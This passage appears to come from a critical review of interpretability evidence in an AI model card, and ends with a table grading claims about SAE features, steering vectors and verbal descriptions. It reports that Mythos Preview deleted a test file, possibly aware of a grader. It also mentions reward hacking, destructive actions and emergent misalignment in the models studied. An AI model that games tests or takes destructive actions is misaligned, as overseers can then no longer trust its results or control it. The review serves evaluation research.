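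The tools in the card sometimes give conflicting results. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file, the descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suggested that its SAEs were too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but the prompt mentioned a reward, so the verbalizer could have inferred a grader from the text. Researchers who use one tool to confirm another should decide beforehand what they will conclude if the results conflict.

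### Verdicts on the claims

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Features with relevant labels are active in some episodes of misconduct | Supported | Several episodes show it, but without rates for similar harmless ones |
| The "guilt" feature shows that the model considered its action wrong | Unsupported | One episode, with no test on new data |
| Calm vectors increase destructive actions | Supported in early versions of Mythos Preview | Opposite emotions had opposite effects, but there were no unrelated vectors |
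| They do so because they represent calm | Unproven | Less reasoning before acting could explain it |
| Desperation drives reward hacking | Plausible but unproven | Steering increased it in Sonnet 4.5, but the vector may represent a situation |
| Persona vectors control the traits they are named after | Partly supported | They beat vectors for other traits, but strong steering damages the answers |
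| A "toxic persona" feature contributes to emergent misalignment | Supported in the models tested | Steering works in both directions |
| Refusal depends largely on one direction | Well supported in the models tested | Large effects in both directions on new prompts |
| Verbal descriptions capture the general theme of a text | Well supported | Researchers checked them against the text |
| A specific sentence in a description reports what the model was thinking | Unsupported | Invented details are common, and no check covers claims about thoughts |
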